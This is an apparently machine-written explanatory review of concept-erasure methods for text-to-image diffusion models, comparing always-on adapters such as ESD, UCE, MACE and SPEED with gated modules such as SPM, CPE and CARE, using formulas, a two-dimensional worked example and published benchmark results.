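# Conditionally Triggered Safety Modules and Always-On Erasure Adapters in Generative Models

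## What are erasure adapters and conditionally triggered modules?

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers train these models on enormous collections of captioned images from the web, so the models can reproduce things the developers don't want, such as a real person's face, a working illustrator's style, or nudity. Concept erasure techniques remove one such thing, called the target concept, from a trained model. The remaining concepts are everything the model should still produce as before. Many methods also need a surrogate concept, which the model produces in place of the target (for example, "a person" instead of a named celebrity).

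The obvious alternative is to retrain the model on cleaned data, which takes a lot of compute. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) report in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that one such attempt, Stable Diffusion 2.0, took 150,000 GPU-hours. On a standard set of risky prompts, that model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for the older version 1.4.

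Another approach, which takes less compute, leaves the model as it is and adds a small set of extra weights that counteract the target concept. If those weights are active in every generation, they are an always-on adapter. A gated module has the same kind of extra weights, but a gate turns them on, fully or partly, only when the target concept seems to be present. Gating is attractive for a target as narrow as one celebrity because nearly every request is about something else.

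### How a diffusion model turns a prompt into a picture

Most erasure research developed around Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly released model from 2022. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes its three components. An autoencoder compresses an image into a much smaller array of numbers, called the latent, and can expand a latent back into an image. A text encoder, usually the one from CLIP (a network trained to match images with captions), splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector called an embedding. The U-Net, a large network, uses these embeddings to generate a latent, which the autoencoder expands into the final image.

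During training, developers add random noise to the latent of a real image and have the U-Net predict that noise, given the caption. The loss is the squared difference between the true and the predicted noise. Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise. At each step, the U-Net estimates the noise in the current latent and a sampler removes part of it, often over 50 steps. The early steps fix the broad layout and the later ones fill in detail. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which presents an erasure method, gives the example of portraits of the actors Paul Walker and Paul Wesley, which begin as the same vague outline of a face and only later become recognizable as either man.

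The prompt enters the U-Net through layers called cross-attention. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, set out the arithmetic. Each position in the unfinished image supplies a query vector q. Each token embedding c supplies a key and a value, through two weight matrices:

k = W_k c, v = W_v c

The layer compares every query with every key and uses the softmax function to turn the results into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the values for each image position. The weights for one token, laid out over the image, form an attention map, which roughly shows where that word affects the image. W_k and W_v are a natural place to intervene for erasure because all the text must pass through them, and the attention maps can be used to locate the concept.

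The text encoder mixes information between tokens, so the embeddings of neighbouring tokens also carry information about the word "puppy". When Lu and colleagues replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt token, the model still drew a puppy.

One more ingredient is classifier-free guidance, which makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. At each step the U-Net predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

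ε_guided = ε(z, ∅) + α [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)], with α > 1

Here z is the current latent and ε is the predicted noise. The bracketed term is in effect the direction in which the prompt moves the image, and several erasure methods reuse it.

Current models differ from earlier ones in ways that matter for erasure. *Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026) describes the FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 families, which replace the U-Net with a transformer and predict a velocity (a direction of travel from noise to image) instead of the noise itself. Their fast versions need one to four steps, and some have guidance built into the weights, so they no longer make a separate prediction for an empty prompt.

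### Adding and merging a low-rank update

The standard form for a small added module comes from language models. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, wanted to adapt a large network without storing a new copy of it for each task. A layer of the network multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation) leaves W frozen and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product has the same shape as W:

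y = Wx + BAx

The two matrices share an inner dimension r, called the rank, which can be very small. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W holds a million numbers, while an update of rank 4 holds 8,000. B starts at zero, so the adapted model starts training with the same outputs as the original.

Because both terms multiply the same x, the sum equals (W + BA)x. Developers can therefore add BA to W once, store the result and discard the separate module. This is called merging, and a merged adapter adds no delay at run time. By comparison, Hu and colleagues found that an earlier kind of adapter, which inserts extra layers, slowed a small language model by 20 to 30% when it handled one short input at a time. Anyone who has kept BA can undo the merge by subtracting it to restore W. However, merging applies the same update to every input in a batch, so developers must keep the modules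 separate to serve different inputs with different updates.

### Three always-on edits: ESD, UCE and MACE

Researchers still measure new erasure methods against three older ones, all of which act on every generation. Only one of them uses adapters.

ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), from Gandikota and colleagues, is ordinary fine-tuning of the existing weights. It takes the guidance formula and flips the sign. A frozen copy of the original model supplies a training target that points away from the concept c:

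ε_new(z, c) → ε_old(z, ∅) − η [ε_old(z, c) − ε_old(z, ∅)]

The number η sets how strongly training pushes the model away from the concept. Training needs only the concept's name, not images, and takes 1,000 small updates. ESD has two variants. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights, so it works mainly when the prompt names the concept, which suits erasing an artist's style. ESD-u changes all the other U-Net weights and suits erasing nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which concerns newer models that predict velocity, still uses ESD as a baseline.

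UCE (Unified Concept Editing) dispenses with training. It looks for a new matrix W, in place of W_k or W_v, that sends each target embedding c to where the old matrix sent the surrogate s, and leaves a list of protected embeddings p where they were:

minimise Σ ‖Wc − W_old s‖² + Σ ‖Wp − W_old p‖²

This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, which is why the literature calls such methods closed-form:

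W = (Σ W_old s cᵀ + Σ W_old p pᵀ)(Σ c cᵀ + Σ p pᵀ)⁻¹

The computation takes less than a minute. Its result is a replacement matrix, with no adapter involved.

MACE (Mass Concept Erasure) combines closed-form edits with adapter training, and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) classes it as a hybrid. The first closed-form step addresses leakage of the target concept into the words around it. For example, it remaps the words near "airplane" to the keys and values they would have had next to "sky". MACE then trains one LoRA adapter per target concept, for 50 steps on eight generated images, to suppress the concept's attention maps. Averaging a hundred such adapters makes them interfere with one another, so a second closed-form step computes a single set of matrices that reproduces what each adapter does on its own target. MACE is therefore an always-on adapter merged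 into the model's weights, and the finished model contains no separate modules.

### What a gate adds

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, write down what ideal erasure would be, in their case for language models that assign a concept label to a text. If the original model's answer for an input is the target concept, the edited model should answer differently. For any other input it should answer exactly as before. That is an if-then rule, and a gated module builds the "if" into the network:

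y = Wx + g(x)·BAx

The gate value g is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates whether the target concept is present. At g = 0 the layer behaves exactly like the original layer, and at g = 1 it behaves like an always-on adapter. The notation g(x) is a simplification, since a gate may depend on the prompt or the unfinished image instead of the input to that one layer. A gate can stay closed when the target is present, which is a missed detection, or open when the target is absent, which is a false trigger.

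It would be wrong to say that a plain adapter ignores its input. The correction BAx depends on x too, as the smallest possible case makes plain. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, use adapters of rank one, called SPMs:

y = Wx + (v_regᵀx)·v_sig

The number v_regᵀx, which measures how far the input points along a learned direction, sets the strength of the erasing signal v_sig. Training can keep this number low for many remaining concepts, but the correction scales linearly with it, with no threshold below which the correction is zero. An input with a tenth of the overlap gets a tenth of the correction, and an input pointing the opposite way gets the correction with its sign reversed. This is one reason always-on edits disturb images they were not meant to change. When Lyu and colleagues install several SPMs in one model, they multiply each correction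 by a further factor γ, computed from the prompt, which is a gate in the sense used here. Because γ changes from one prompt to the next, the corrections cannot be merged permanently into the model's weights.

Training alone can make an eraser selective. The eraser in *Receler* (2023) is trained with a loss term that penalises any output outside the image region where the target's attention map is strong. It thus learns to produce little output elsewhere, but no separate gate value switches it off during generation.

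A hard gate takes only the values 0 and 1, typically by comparing a score with a threshold, while a soft gate can also take values in between. Fereidouni and colleagues test both kinds in language models. Their hard gate suppresses a neuron's activation whenever it falls within the range typical of the target concept. Their soft gate shrinks the activation in proportion to the estimated probability that the target concept caused it, so ambiguous values are reduced less. The soft gate helps when concepts share neurons, as they often do.

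They also differ in what they decide about:

- A gate per prompt, like the factor γ, sets one value for the whole generation.
- A gate per token singles out the words that carry the target concept.
- A gate per image position confines the correction to part of the picture.
- A gate per denoising step can change its value as the image takes shape. *Concept Corrector* (2025) checks for concepts at two chosen steps, an earlier one when structure is visible and a later one when details are.

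Real designs mix these options. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a hard threshold to tokens, then a soft gate to each image position, and recomputes the result at every step. It scales attention to the target's tokens rather than a LoRA update, but the gating logic is the same.

### Filters are something else

Image services have long used cruder forms of detection. A prompt blocklist rejects requests that contain certain words. An output checker inspects the finished image, and the checker included with Stable Diffusion returns a black image if it finds something unsafe. Neither changes how the model generates images. A gated module may use much the same detection, but when it is triggered, the user still gets an image, with the target concept replaced or missing. Services that rewrite a risky prompt before passing it on fall in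 between, since they change the request but not the network. These approaches can be used together, and Lyu and colleagues present their modules as one layer of defence among several.

Anyone with the code for an openly released model can delete its filters. This was the original argument for changing the weights themselves, as ESD does. The same objection applies to a gated module that sits beside the weights.

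### How researchers measure erasure

Efficacy is how completely the target concept disappears from the outputs. The usual test is to prompt for the concept and measure the fraction of outputs in which a classifier still recognises it. In their survey, Kim and Qi call this fraction the "Erasure Success Rate", which is confusing because a lower value means better erasure. Specificity is how little the outputs for remaining concepts change. Robustness is how well the erasure holds for rephrased, indirect or hostile prompts, of which synonyms are the easiest test.

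Lu and colleagues ran the same tests on the three older methods, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first three columns below are averages over ten models, each edited to remove one everyday object, such as a cat or an airplane. The last three come from separate models edited to remove nudity.

| Model | Target still recognised (%) | Synonyms still recognised (%) | Other objects recognised (%) | Nudity detections | FID | CLIP score |
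|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 98.6 | 83.6 | 98.6 | 743 | 14.04 | 31.34 |
| ESD-x | 26.9 | 31.6 | 97.3 | 315 | 14.41 | 30.69 |
| ESD-u | 18.3 | 16.3 | 86.8 | 123 | 15.10 | 30.21 |
| UCE | 13.5 | 23.2 | 98.5 | 182 | 14.07 | 30.85 |
| MACE | 8.5 | 10.5 | 97.4 | 111 | 13.42 | 29.41 |

These figures come from the MACE team, so MACE's lead deserves some caution, but the differences among the other methods are still informative. ESD-u erases more thoroughly than ESD-x but does more damage to unrelated objects. Raising the strength setting η within ESD-u has a similar effect. In the ESD experiments, η = 1 removed 83% of nudity and reduced classification accuracy on unrelated objects by 7%, while η = 10 removed 92% and reduced accuracy by 34%.

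The nudity column uses I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts written by real users, many of which don't mention nudity. NudeNet, a detector, then counts exposed body parts in the resulting images. These counts are comparable only within one paper. The same unedited model scores 743 here and 796 in the ESD paper, and detection thresholds vary from 0.6 in the MACE tests to 0.2 in Ziv and Sharif's. Ziv and Sharif also found that I2P was too mild to be a demanding test, and used 1,000 prompts from a more explicit collection for their main results.

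FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how different two sets of images are, so a lower value means they are more alike. Researchers generally compute it between real photographs and images generated from 30,000 captions in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The CLIP score measures how well each image matches its caption. Both scores are weak evidence of specificity, because MACE's FID is better than the unedited model's, and Lu and colleagues note that fine-tuning does not move the two scores in a consistent direction.

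The deeper problem is that FID compares whole sets of images, so it cannot show whether an individual image has changed. In the UCE experiments, FID moved only from 14.49 to 15.09 after Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists. But LPIPS, which measures the visible difference between images generated before and after erasure from the same prompt and starting noise, rose from 0.05 after one erasure to 0.30 after 100. Image-by-image comparison is therefore more informative for judging a gate, which is meant to leave unrelated images unchanged.

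Testing robustness requires attacks. The attacks that Kim and Qi survey search automatically for a prompt, sometimes a meaningless string, that brings the erased concept back, and several work without any access to the image model's internals. Against a gated module, such a search can succeed by finding wording that keeps the gate closed, or wording that the module fails to correct once the gate is open.

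## Why does an always-on adapter change images it was not meant to change?

Related words have similar embeddings, so an always-on adapter nearly always applies part of its correction to the neighbours of the target concept. In *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) use this observation to argue mathematically for gating, and they build a gated method called CPE. Their argument concerns edits to the key and value matrices, W_k and W_v, in the cross-attention layers.

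### The mathematical argument for a gate

Let ΔW be the change that an edit makes to one of these matrices. For a LoRA adapter, ΔW is the product BA. Let E be a matrix whose columns are the embeddings of the tokens in a prompt. The edit then adds ΔW_k E to the keys and ΔW_v E to the values. Theorem 1 in the CPE paper puts a ceiling on how much this can change the layer's output:

‖change in output‖ ≤ Σ_h (C₁‖ΔW_k E‖ + C₂‖ΔW_v E‖)

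The double bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which measures overall size. The sum runs over the layer's heads h, which are parallel copies of the attention calculation. C₁ and C₂ depend on the original weights and on the largest inputs the layer receives, but not on the edit. The proof treats values and keys separately. The output is built from a weighted average of the values, so changing the values can change the output only by a limited amount. Changing the keys alters the weights in that average, and softmax limits how much those weights can change.

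To erase the target, an edit has to make ΔW E large for prompts that contain it, because otherwise the ceiling keeps the output close to the original. For all other prompts, ΔW E should be small. Theorem 2 gives its average size for the remaining concepts. Lee and colleagues assume that the token embeddings of these concepts form clusters, each shaped like a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions). Cluster r has a share π_r of the embeddings, a centre μ_r, and a variance σ_r² that is the same in every direction. Then:

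average of ‖ΔW E‖² = C₃‖ΔW‖² + Σ_r π_r‖ΔW μ_r‖²

Here C₃ is the average variance, Σ_r π_r σ_r². The proof in the appendix also multiplies C₃ by the number of tokens, which the main text omits, but this doesn't change the argument.

The formula comes from splitting each embedding into its cluster's centre and a random deviation from that centre. An edit can in principle leave every centre unchanged, which makes the sum over clusters zero, but it still affects the deviations because they are equally likely to point in any direction, including any direction the edit acts on. The term C₃‖ΔW‖² is therefore positive for any edit, and it quadruples when the edit's strength doubles.

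Corollary 1 multiplies the correction by a factor that depends on the input's cluster. If that factor is a single gate value, both terms shrink with its square. Proposition 1 covers the extreme case, where the detector outputs 1 for the target and 0 for everything else, so the average change for remaining concepts is zero. This is nearly true by definition, since an edit that is off for all other concepts cannot change them. Lee and colleagues concede that finding such a detector is "infeasible". One difficulty is that different concepts share words. If the target is Bill Clinton, the detector has to react to "Bill" in his name but ignore it in Bill Murray's, so it must account for how the tokens in a prompt relate to each other.

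The theorems also have limits. Theorem 1 gives only an upper bound, so the output may change little even when the bound is high. Lee and colleagues separately assume that a change in a layer's output carries through to the image. More importantly, Theorem 2 assumes that embeddings vary equally in all directions. If the remaining concepts instead vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, a strong edit that responds only to the directions with little variation could do little damage. A careful edit might therefore work without a gate.

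### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. The target is (1, 0), and a neighbouring concept that the model should keep is (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1. A rank-one edit that responds to the direction (1, 0) moves each embedding in proportion to its overlap with that direction, which is 1 for the target and 0.8 for the neighbour. An always-on edit therefore moves the neighbour 80% as far as the target.

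Now multiply the correction by a gate value that depends on the overlap s:

g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−50(s − 0.9)))

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It passes 0.5 at the threshold of 0.9, and the steepness of 50 makes the switch fairly abrupt. For the neighbour, g is about 0.007, so the correction is 0.007 × 0.8, or about 0.5% of the full amount. The target still receives 99% of the full correction.

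The difficulty is a paraphrase of the target, perhaps a nickname, with an overlap of 0.85. An always-on edit moves it 85% as far as the target. With the gate, it moves only about 6% as far, which amounts to a missed detection. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 recovers most of the correction for the paraphrase, but the neighbour then gets half of its old correction back:

| Input | Overlap | Always-on | Gate, threshold 0.9 | Gate, threshold 0.8 |
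|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1.00 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.85 | 85% | 6% | 79% |
| Neighbour | 0.80 | 80% | 0.5% | 40% |

A much steeper gate with its threshold between 0.80 and 0.85 would handle all three inputs well, but a developer would have to know where that gap lies. If some paraphrase overlaps with the target less than some neighbour does, no threshold on overlap can separate the two. The gate then needs a better detection score than the overlap the edit uses.

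### Side effects in experiments

Lee and colleagues used several methods to erase the styles of 100 artists from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then prompted the edited models for images of 100 celebrities, none of whom the edits targeted, and ran a celebrity detector on the images. The table also lists the FID for ordinary COCO captions.

| Model | Celebrities still recognised (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
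| Unedited | 90.86 | 14.04 |
| ESD-x | 81.41 | 15.19 |
| ESD-u | 29.28 | 17.07 |
| MACE | 10.79 | 12.71 |
| UCE | 3.71 | 77.72 |
| CPE (gated) | 89.80 | 14.20 |

With MACE, the model lost the ability to generate most celebrities, even though its FID improved. MACE did much better in another test, where it erased 50 celebrities and explicitly protected others. Recognition of the protected celebrities stayed at 84.64%. An always-on edit can thus preserve the kinds of concept that developers remember to protect and still seriously damage others.

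UCE's row should be read with caution because the FID barely rose in Gandikota and colleagues' own test with 100 artists. The two teams probably used different settings. CPE's good result can't be attributed to the gate alone, because CPE's training also includes a term that protects chosen concepts.

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025), an independent study, examined smaller edits in more detail. The researchers combined 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car". They tested six erasure methods and generated four images per prompt from each edited model. They then used CLIP and three models that answer questions about images to check whether the requested object was there.

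Accuracy, as judged by CLIP, fell from 92% to between 53% and 67% for objects that the edited model should have kept. It fell most for objects similar to the target. Erasing "cup", for example, lowered accuracy on "wine glass" from 91% to between 41% and 47% in the four methods for which Saha and colleagues report this case. Erasing "blue couch" also left the models unable to draw a blue chair.

These losses are far larger than the ones Lu and colleagues measured after erasing single objects. The tests used different objects, prompts and classifiers, so the typical size of the damage remains uncertain. The finding that close neighbours are damaged more is better supported, since it held for all six methods, as the overlap argument predicts. However, not all six methods are clearly always-on. The full design of one of them, Lyu and colleagues' SPM, includes a gate, and SPM had the lowest accuracy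 on retained objects according to CLIP.

Saha and colleagues also found that attributes leak from the target to other objects. Their prompts paired a target that had an attribute with a second object, such as a wooden bench and a bird. The second object wrongly took on the attribute in 35% of cases in the unedited model and in 52 to 61% of cases in the edited models. In the bench example, the model's attention for "wooden" moved to the bird once the bench was gone, producing a wooden bird. A gate that sets one value for the whole prompt would not prevent this, because the target is in the prompt and the gate should open. A gate that works on individual tokens or image positions is more likely to prevent it.

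An edit that spreads to neighbouring concepts can still miss some of what it should cover. When Saha and colleagues erased "vehicle", the models still produced cars, buses and other vehicles in 92 to 95% of cases, compared with 96% before the edit.

Erasing many related concepts can also damage the parent category they belong to. In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that images for the plain prompt "person" deteriorated as they erased more celebrities. All celebrities share the features that make up a human face and body, so repeated edits against individuals degrade those features too. In sample images after 30 erasures within one category, models edited with MACE and SPM could no longer produce a coherent person or bird. After erasing 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four sexual concepts together, the CLIP score for parent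 categories, where higher is better, was 22.05 for ESD-u, 24.81 for UCE and 25.51 for MACE. The comparison gives no score for the unedited model, so these numbers rank the methods but don't show how much each one lowered the score.

### Making the edit more careful instead

In the two-dimensional example, an edit can correct the target without changing the neighbour, even with no gate. The direction (0.6, −0.8) is at right angles to the neighbour (0.8, 0.6), so an edit that responds only to this direction leaves the neighbour unchanged. The target's overlap with this direction is 0.6, so making the edit 1.67 times stronger restores the full correction.

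This works because the developer knows which neighbour to protect. A second neighbour at (0.8, −0.6), which the developer did not think of, would now move 160% as far as the target. The developer cannot protect both neighbours, because no direction in a plane is at right angles to both. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so the developer can protect far more neighbours, but the number is still limited.

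*SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to UCE's closed-form editing. UCE minimises a sum of errors, so it generally leaves a small error on every protected concept. SPEED instead requires the edit to have no effect on the protected embeddings, by restricting ΔW to their null space, meaning the directions at right angles to all of them. If embeddings have d dimensions and the protected ones span r of these, d − r dimensions remain for the edit, so a longer list of protected concepts leaves fewer. When too few remain, the method has to include directions in which the protected concepts vary slightly, and the guarantee becomes approximate.

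Li and colleagues therefore estimate how far an unconstrained edit would move each concept on the list and drop those that would move less than average. They add slightly altered copies of the remaining concepts to cover more of the space around them. They also require the edit to leave the start-of-prompt token and the empty prompt unchanged, because every generation uses them. These refinements matter more than the null-space constraint. After Van Gogh's style was erased, the FID between images of four other artists' styles before and after the edit averaged 50.4 with the constraint alone and 29.4 with the full method. The average for plain UCE, calculated from figures in the same paper, is 44.5.

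SPEED avoids much of the unintended change that earlier always-on edits cause. After Li and colleagues used SPEED to erase 100 celebrities, a detector still recognised 85.54% of images of other celebrities, compared with 89.66% for the unedited model, 80.20% for MACE and 20.92% for UCE. SPEED thus lost less than half as much as MACE, and the edit took five seconds instead of about half an hour. The loss grew from about half a percentage point with ten celebrities erased to about four points with 100, as one would expect if the space available for edits shrinks as more celebrities are erased.

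With 50 celebrities erased, SPEED kept recognition of the others at 88.48%, about the same as the 88.26% that Lee and colleagues report for the gated CPE in a similar test. CPE erased its targets more thoroughly, with 0.37% still recognised against 3.46% for SPEED. The tests used different sampling settings, so they don't establish which method is better, but SPEED's result shows that a model can still generate recognisable images of other celebrities without a gate.

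Tu and colleagues build the same principle into a LoRA adapter, SuPLoRA, to protect parent categories. In the adapter BA, the matrix A determines which input directions the adapter responds to, and B determines what it adds. (Tu and colleagues use the letters the other way round.) SuPLoRA finds the main directions in the embeddings of descriptions of the parent concept, such as "person". It sets A to respond only to directions at right angles to these, freezes A, and trains only B. Inputs along the parent's main directions then produce no correction, regardless of how B is trained. One adapter handles a group of related targets, such as all the celebrities.

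In the test with 64 erased concepts, SuPLoRA scored 26.09 on parent categories, compared with 25.51 for MACE. SPM scored 26.00, but only because it erased less. A classifier still recognised 65% of its target objects, compared with 4% for SuPLoRA. Most of SuPLoRA's benefit to parent categories came from training fewer weights, and little came from pointing A away from the parent. In a further comparison, an ordinary LoRA adapter scored 25.19, one with a frozen but randomly chosen A scored 26.08, and SuPLoRA scored 26.21. The choice of directions helped more with individual celebrities whom the model should keep. Their recognition rate was 79% with ordinary LoRA, 81% with the random frozen A and 83% with SuPLoRA.

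SuPLoRA's protection is exact only for individual adapters. Tu and colleagues then merge all the adapters into one matrix by least squares, as MACE does, which reintroduces small errors. The method also depends on targets sharing a parent concept, and Tu and colleagues acknowledge that it may work less well when the targets don't share one.

A gated method can benefit from a better direction too. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, present CARE, which builds on an earlier gated method called AdaVD. During generation, AdaVD subtracts from each value vector its component along the target's value vector t, and a sigmoid gate scales the subtraction. CARE keeps this gate but replaces t with a different direction:

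d = (S + λI)⁻¹ t

The matrix S records the directions in which a few retained concepts, six by default, have large values. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks the parts of t that lie in those directions. I is the identity matrix, and a smaller λ gives stronger protection. In the two-dimensional example, with the neighbour as the only retained concept, a very large λ gives the original direction (1, 0), and a λ close to zero gives (0.6, −0.8), the same as the null-space edit. At λ = 0.2, the neighbour's overlap with d is 29% of the target's, down from 80%.

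When Upman and colleagues erased Bruce Lee, the FID between images of Tom Cruise before and after the edit was 5.89 with CARE and 13.11 with AdaVD. CARE also erased Bruce Lee more thoroughly, with a CLIP score of 18.42 compared with 20.67 for AdaVD. The AdaVD figures come from that method's original evaluation, but Upman and colleagues also ran both methods in a smaller test and got a similar result for Tom Cruise, 6.53 with CARE and 11.72 with AdaVD. Both methods use the same gate, so the gate alone evidently left some avoidable damage.

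Too much protection cancels the erasure. In the smaller test, lowering λ from 0.2 to 0.1 raised Bruce Lee's CLIP score from 17 to 30, almost the unedited model's score. When Mickey Mouse and Snoopy were both targets, CARE also erased Mickey Mouse less completely than AdaVD did.

SPEED, which has no gate, can be roughly compared with these gated methods. The SPEED and CARE papers both report how much erasing Snoopy changed images of Mickey Mouse. The change, measured by FID, was 23.41 with SPEED, 5.72 with AdaVD and 4.43 with CARE. MACE appears in both papers, with an FID of 105.97 in SPEED's and 118.01 in CARE's, so differences in test settings are unlikely to explain the whole gap. But SPEED permanently rewrites the weights, while AdaVD and CARE adjust value vectors during generation, so the gate may account for only part of the difference.

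## How does a gate that reads the prompt work?

The simplest gated designs compare the prompt with the target concept and set one gate value per prompt, before the first denoising step. This approach started with SPM, the rank-one adapter, which Lyu and colleagues released in December 2023 and presented at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2024.

### How SPM learns to erase

An SPM adds the correction (v_regᵀx)·v_sig to the output of each linear and convolutional layer in the U-Net, with a separate pair of vectors for each layer. These vectors make up about 0.05% of the model's parameters. For the target concept, training uses the same formula as ESD, with the empty prompt as the surrogate in almost all experiments. Unlike ESD, SPM keeps the original weights frozen and adds a second loss term, latent anchoring, to protect other concepts.

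At each training step, latent anchoring samples a few other text embeddings p and penalises ‖ε_SPM(z, p) − ε(z, p)‖², the squared difference between the noise predictions with and without the adapter. The probability of sampling p is proportional to 1 − |cos(p, c)|, where c is the target's embedding and cos is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors align. An embedding with a similarity of 0.2 to the target is therefore sampled eight times as often as one with a similarity of 0.9. Lyu and colleagues chose this weighting so that the erasure would extend to synonyms, but it also gives the least protection to the most similar concepts that the model should keep. In one failure case, erasing Mickey Mouse visibly altered Minnie Mouse.

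### How SPM calculates its gate value

The gate value γ, which Lyu and colleagues compute in a step called Facilitated Transport, is the larger of two scores:

γ = max(s_f, s_t)

The first score, s_f, is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the concept's name and the whole prompt. The second score, s_t, is the share of tokens in the concept's name that also occur in the prompt.

Lyu and colleagues use the prompt "The swirling night sky above the village, in the style of Van Gogh" to show why similarity alone is not enough. Its similarity to "Van Gogh" is only 0.46, because most of the words describe a village at night. A gate based only on similarity would apply less than half of the correction, even though the prompt names the target. But the prompt contains all the tokens of the name, so s_t is 1 and the gate opens fully.

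The token score runs into the shared-word problem that Lee and colleagues describe for Bill Clinton and Bill Murray. Suppose that the target is "Bill Clinton" and that each of the two names is one token:

| Prompt | Share of target tokens present | Gate value |
|---|---|---|
| a portrait of Bill Clinton | 1 | 1 |
| a portrait of Bill Murray | 0.5 | at least 0.5 |
| Bill Murray visits Clinton, Iowa | 1 | 1 |
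| the 42nd president of the United States | 0 | similarity alone |

The second and third prompts are false triggers. The third opens the gate completely because the score doesn't depend on the order of the tokens or on whether they belong together. The last prompt describes the target without naming him, so the strength of the correction depends entirely on the CLIP similarity between the two texts.

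An open gate doesn't necessarily ruin the image, because the adapter's response v_regᵀx may be small. Lyu and colleagues show sample images in which the model still draws an ordinary mouse after they erase "Mickey Mouse". They credit their similarity measure, which they consider more accurate than token overlap. But the gate takes the larger of the two scores, so if "mouse" is one of two tokens in the target's name, the gate is at least half open. In that case, latent anchoring is probably the main reason the model can still draw the mouse.

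The formula also has no threshold, so an unrelated prompt with a similarity of 0.2 to the target still receives a fifth of the correction. With nudity, the gate can apply too little of the correction, because many prompts that lead to nude images never mention nudity. For this concept, Lyu and colleagues set γ to 2, outside the usual range of 0 to 1, trained the adapter five times as long and raised the erasure strength η. With these settings, SPM reduced the number of exposed body parts on I2P by 85.3%. They also recommend doubling γ for artistic styles.

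### What SPM gains and loses

In their main test, Lyu and colleagues erased Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated 800 images per concept from 80 prompt templates. The first column below gives the CLIP error rate, the percentage of Snoopy images that CLIP matched to the surrogate concept instead of Snoopy, so a higher number means better erasure. The other columns give the FID between images made before and after the edit. The comparison includes ESD and two other fine-tuning methods, Concept Ablation and Selective Amnesia.

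| Method | CLIP error rate, Snoopy (%) | Mickey | SpongeBob | Pikachu | Dog | Legislator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 77.62 | 129.07 | 113.90 | 72.18 | 45.94 | 55.18 |
| Concept Ablation | 5.50 | 110.85 | 79.49 | 71.22 | 96.36 | 55.74 |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.25 | 53.64 | 57.65 | 42.95 | 75.72 | 47.42 |
| SPM | 20.12 | 28.39 | 30.75 | 18.61 | 10.11 | 7.40 |

SPM changed the remaining concepts far less than the other methods, but it erased Snoopy much less completely than ESD did. Lyu and colleagues consider the erasure sufficient because Snoopy no longer appears in their sample images. They argue that lowering the CLIP scores further mostly changes other parts of the picture, such as the background.

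The three baselines are fine-tuned models, not the same adapter with its gate removed. SPM differs from ESD in its frozen weights, its anchoring loss and its gate, so the table can't show how much each contributed.

Adding more SPMs weakens the protection of concepts that aren't being erased. When Lyu and colleagues erased Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob together, the FID for Pikachu was 33.19, up from 18.61 with Snoopy alone. For ESD, it rose from 72.18 to 137.23. Snoopy's erasure improved slightly, with a CLIP error rate of 25.75%, probably because a prompt about Snoopy also partly opens the gates for Mickey and SpongeBob, and the corrections add up.

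Later tests by another team suggest that weak erasure is a real problem for SPM. In *MapRoute* (CVPR 2026), Li, Liang and colleagues erased everyday objects such as airplanes and birds, one at a time. After erasure with SPM, a classifier still recognised the target in 95% of images on average, almost as often as before the edit. These prompts name the target, so SPM's gate should have been fully open, and the adapter itself must have been too weak. SPM did much better with two celebrities, Adam Driver and Adriana Lima, whom a detector recognised in only about 3% of images.

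The evidence on SPM's specificity is less consistent. In the object tests, a classifier recognised 99.5% of the other objects, which is unsurprising because the adapter barely changed its own target. In the tests by Saha and colleagues, SPM scored worst on specificity.

### MapRoute: choosing the nearest targets

MapRoute edits the prompt's embedding before it reaches the U-Net and leaves the U-Net itself unchanged. It trains one small network, called a Mapper, for each target concept. A Mapper should turn the target's embedding into the surrogate's and return every other embedding unchanged. Each of its three layers includes GELU, a nonlinear function, although the paper describes the mapping as linear.

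Training has two stages:

1. The Mapper learns to copy its input. The training data are the embeddings of 15,000 common words and two-word phrases from image captions. On random test vectors, the average squared error after this stage is about one in a million.
2. The Mapper learns to replace the target with the surrogate. Two further loss terms penalise changes to the 15,000 common concepts and to a list of 8,578 names of people.

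Li and colleagues report that a surrogate unrelated to the target, as in the pair "automobile" and "Van Gogh", erases the target about as well as a related one. However, a user who asks for a car would presumably get something unhelpful.

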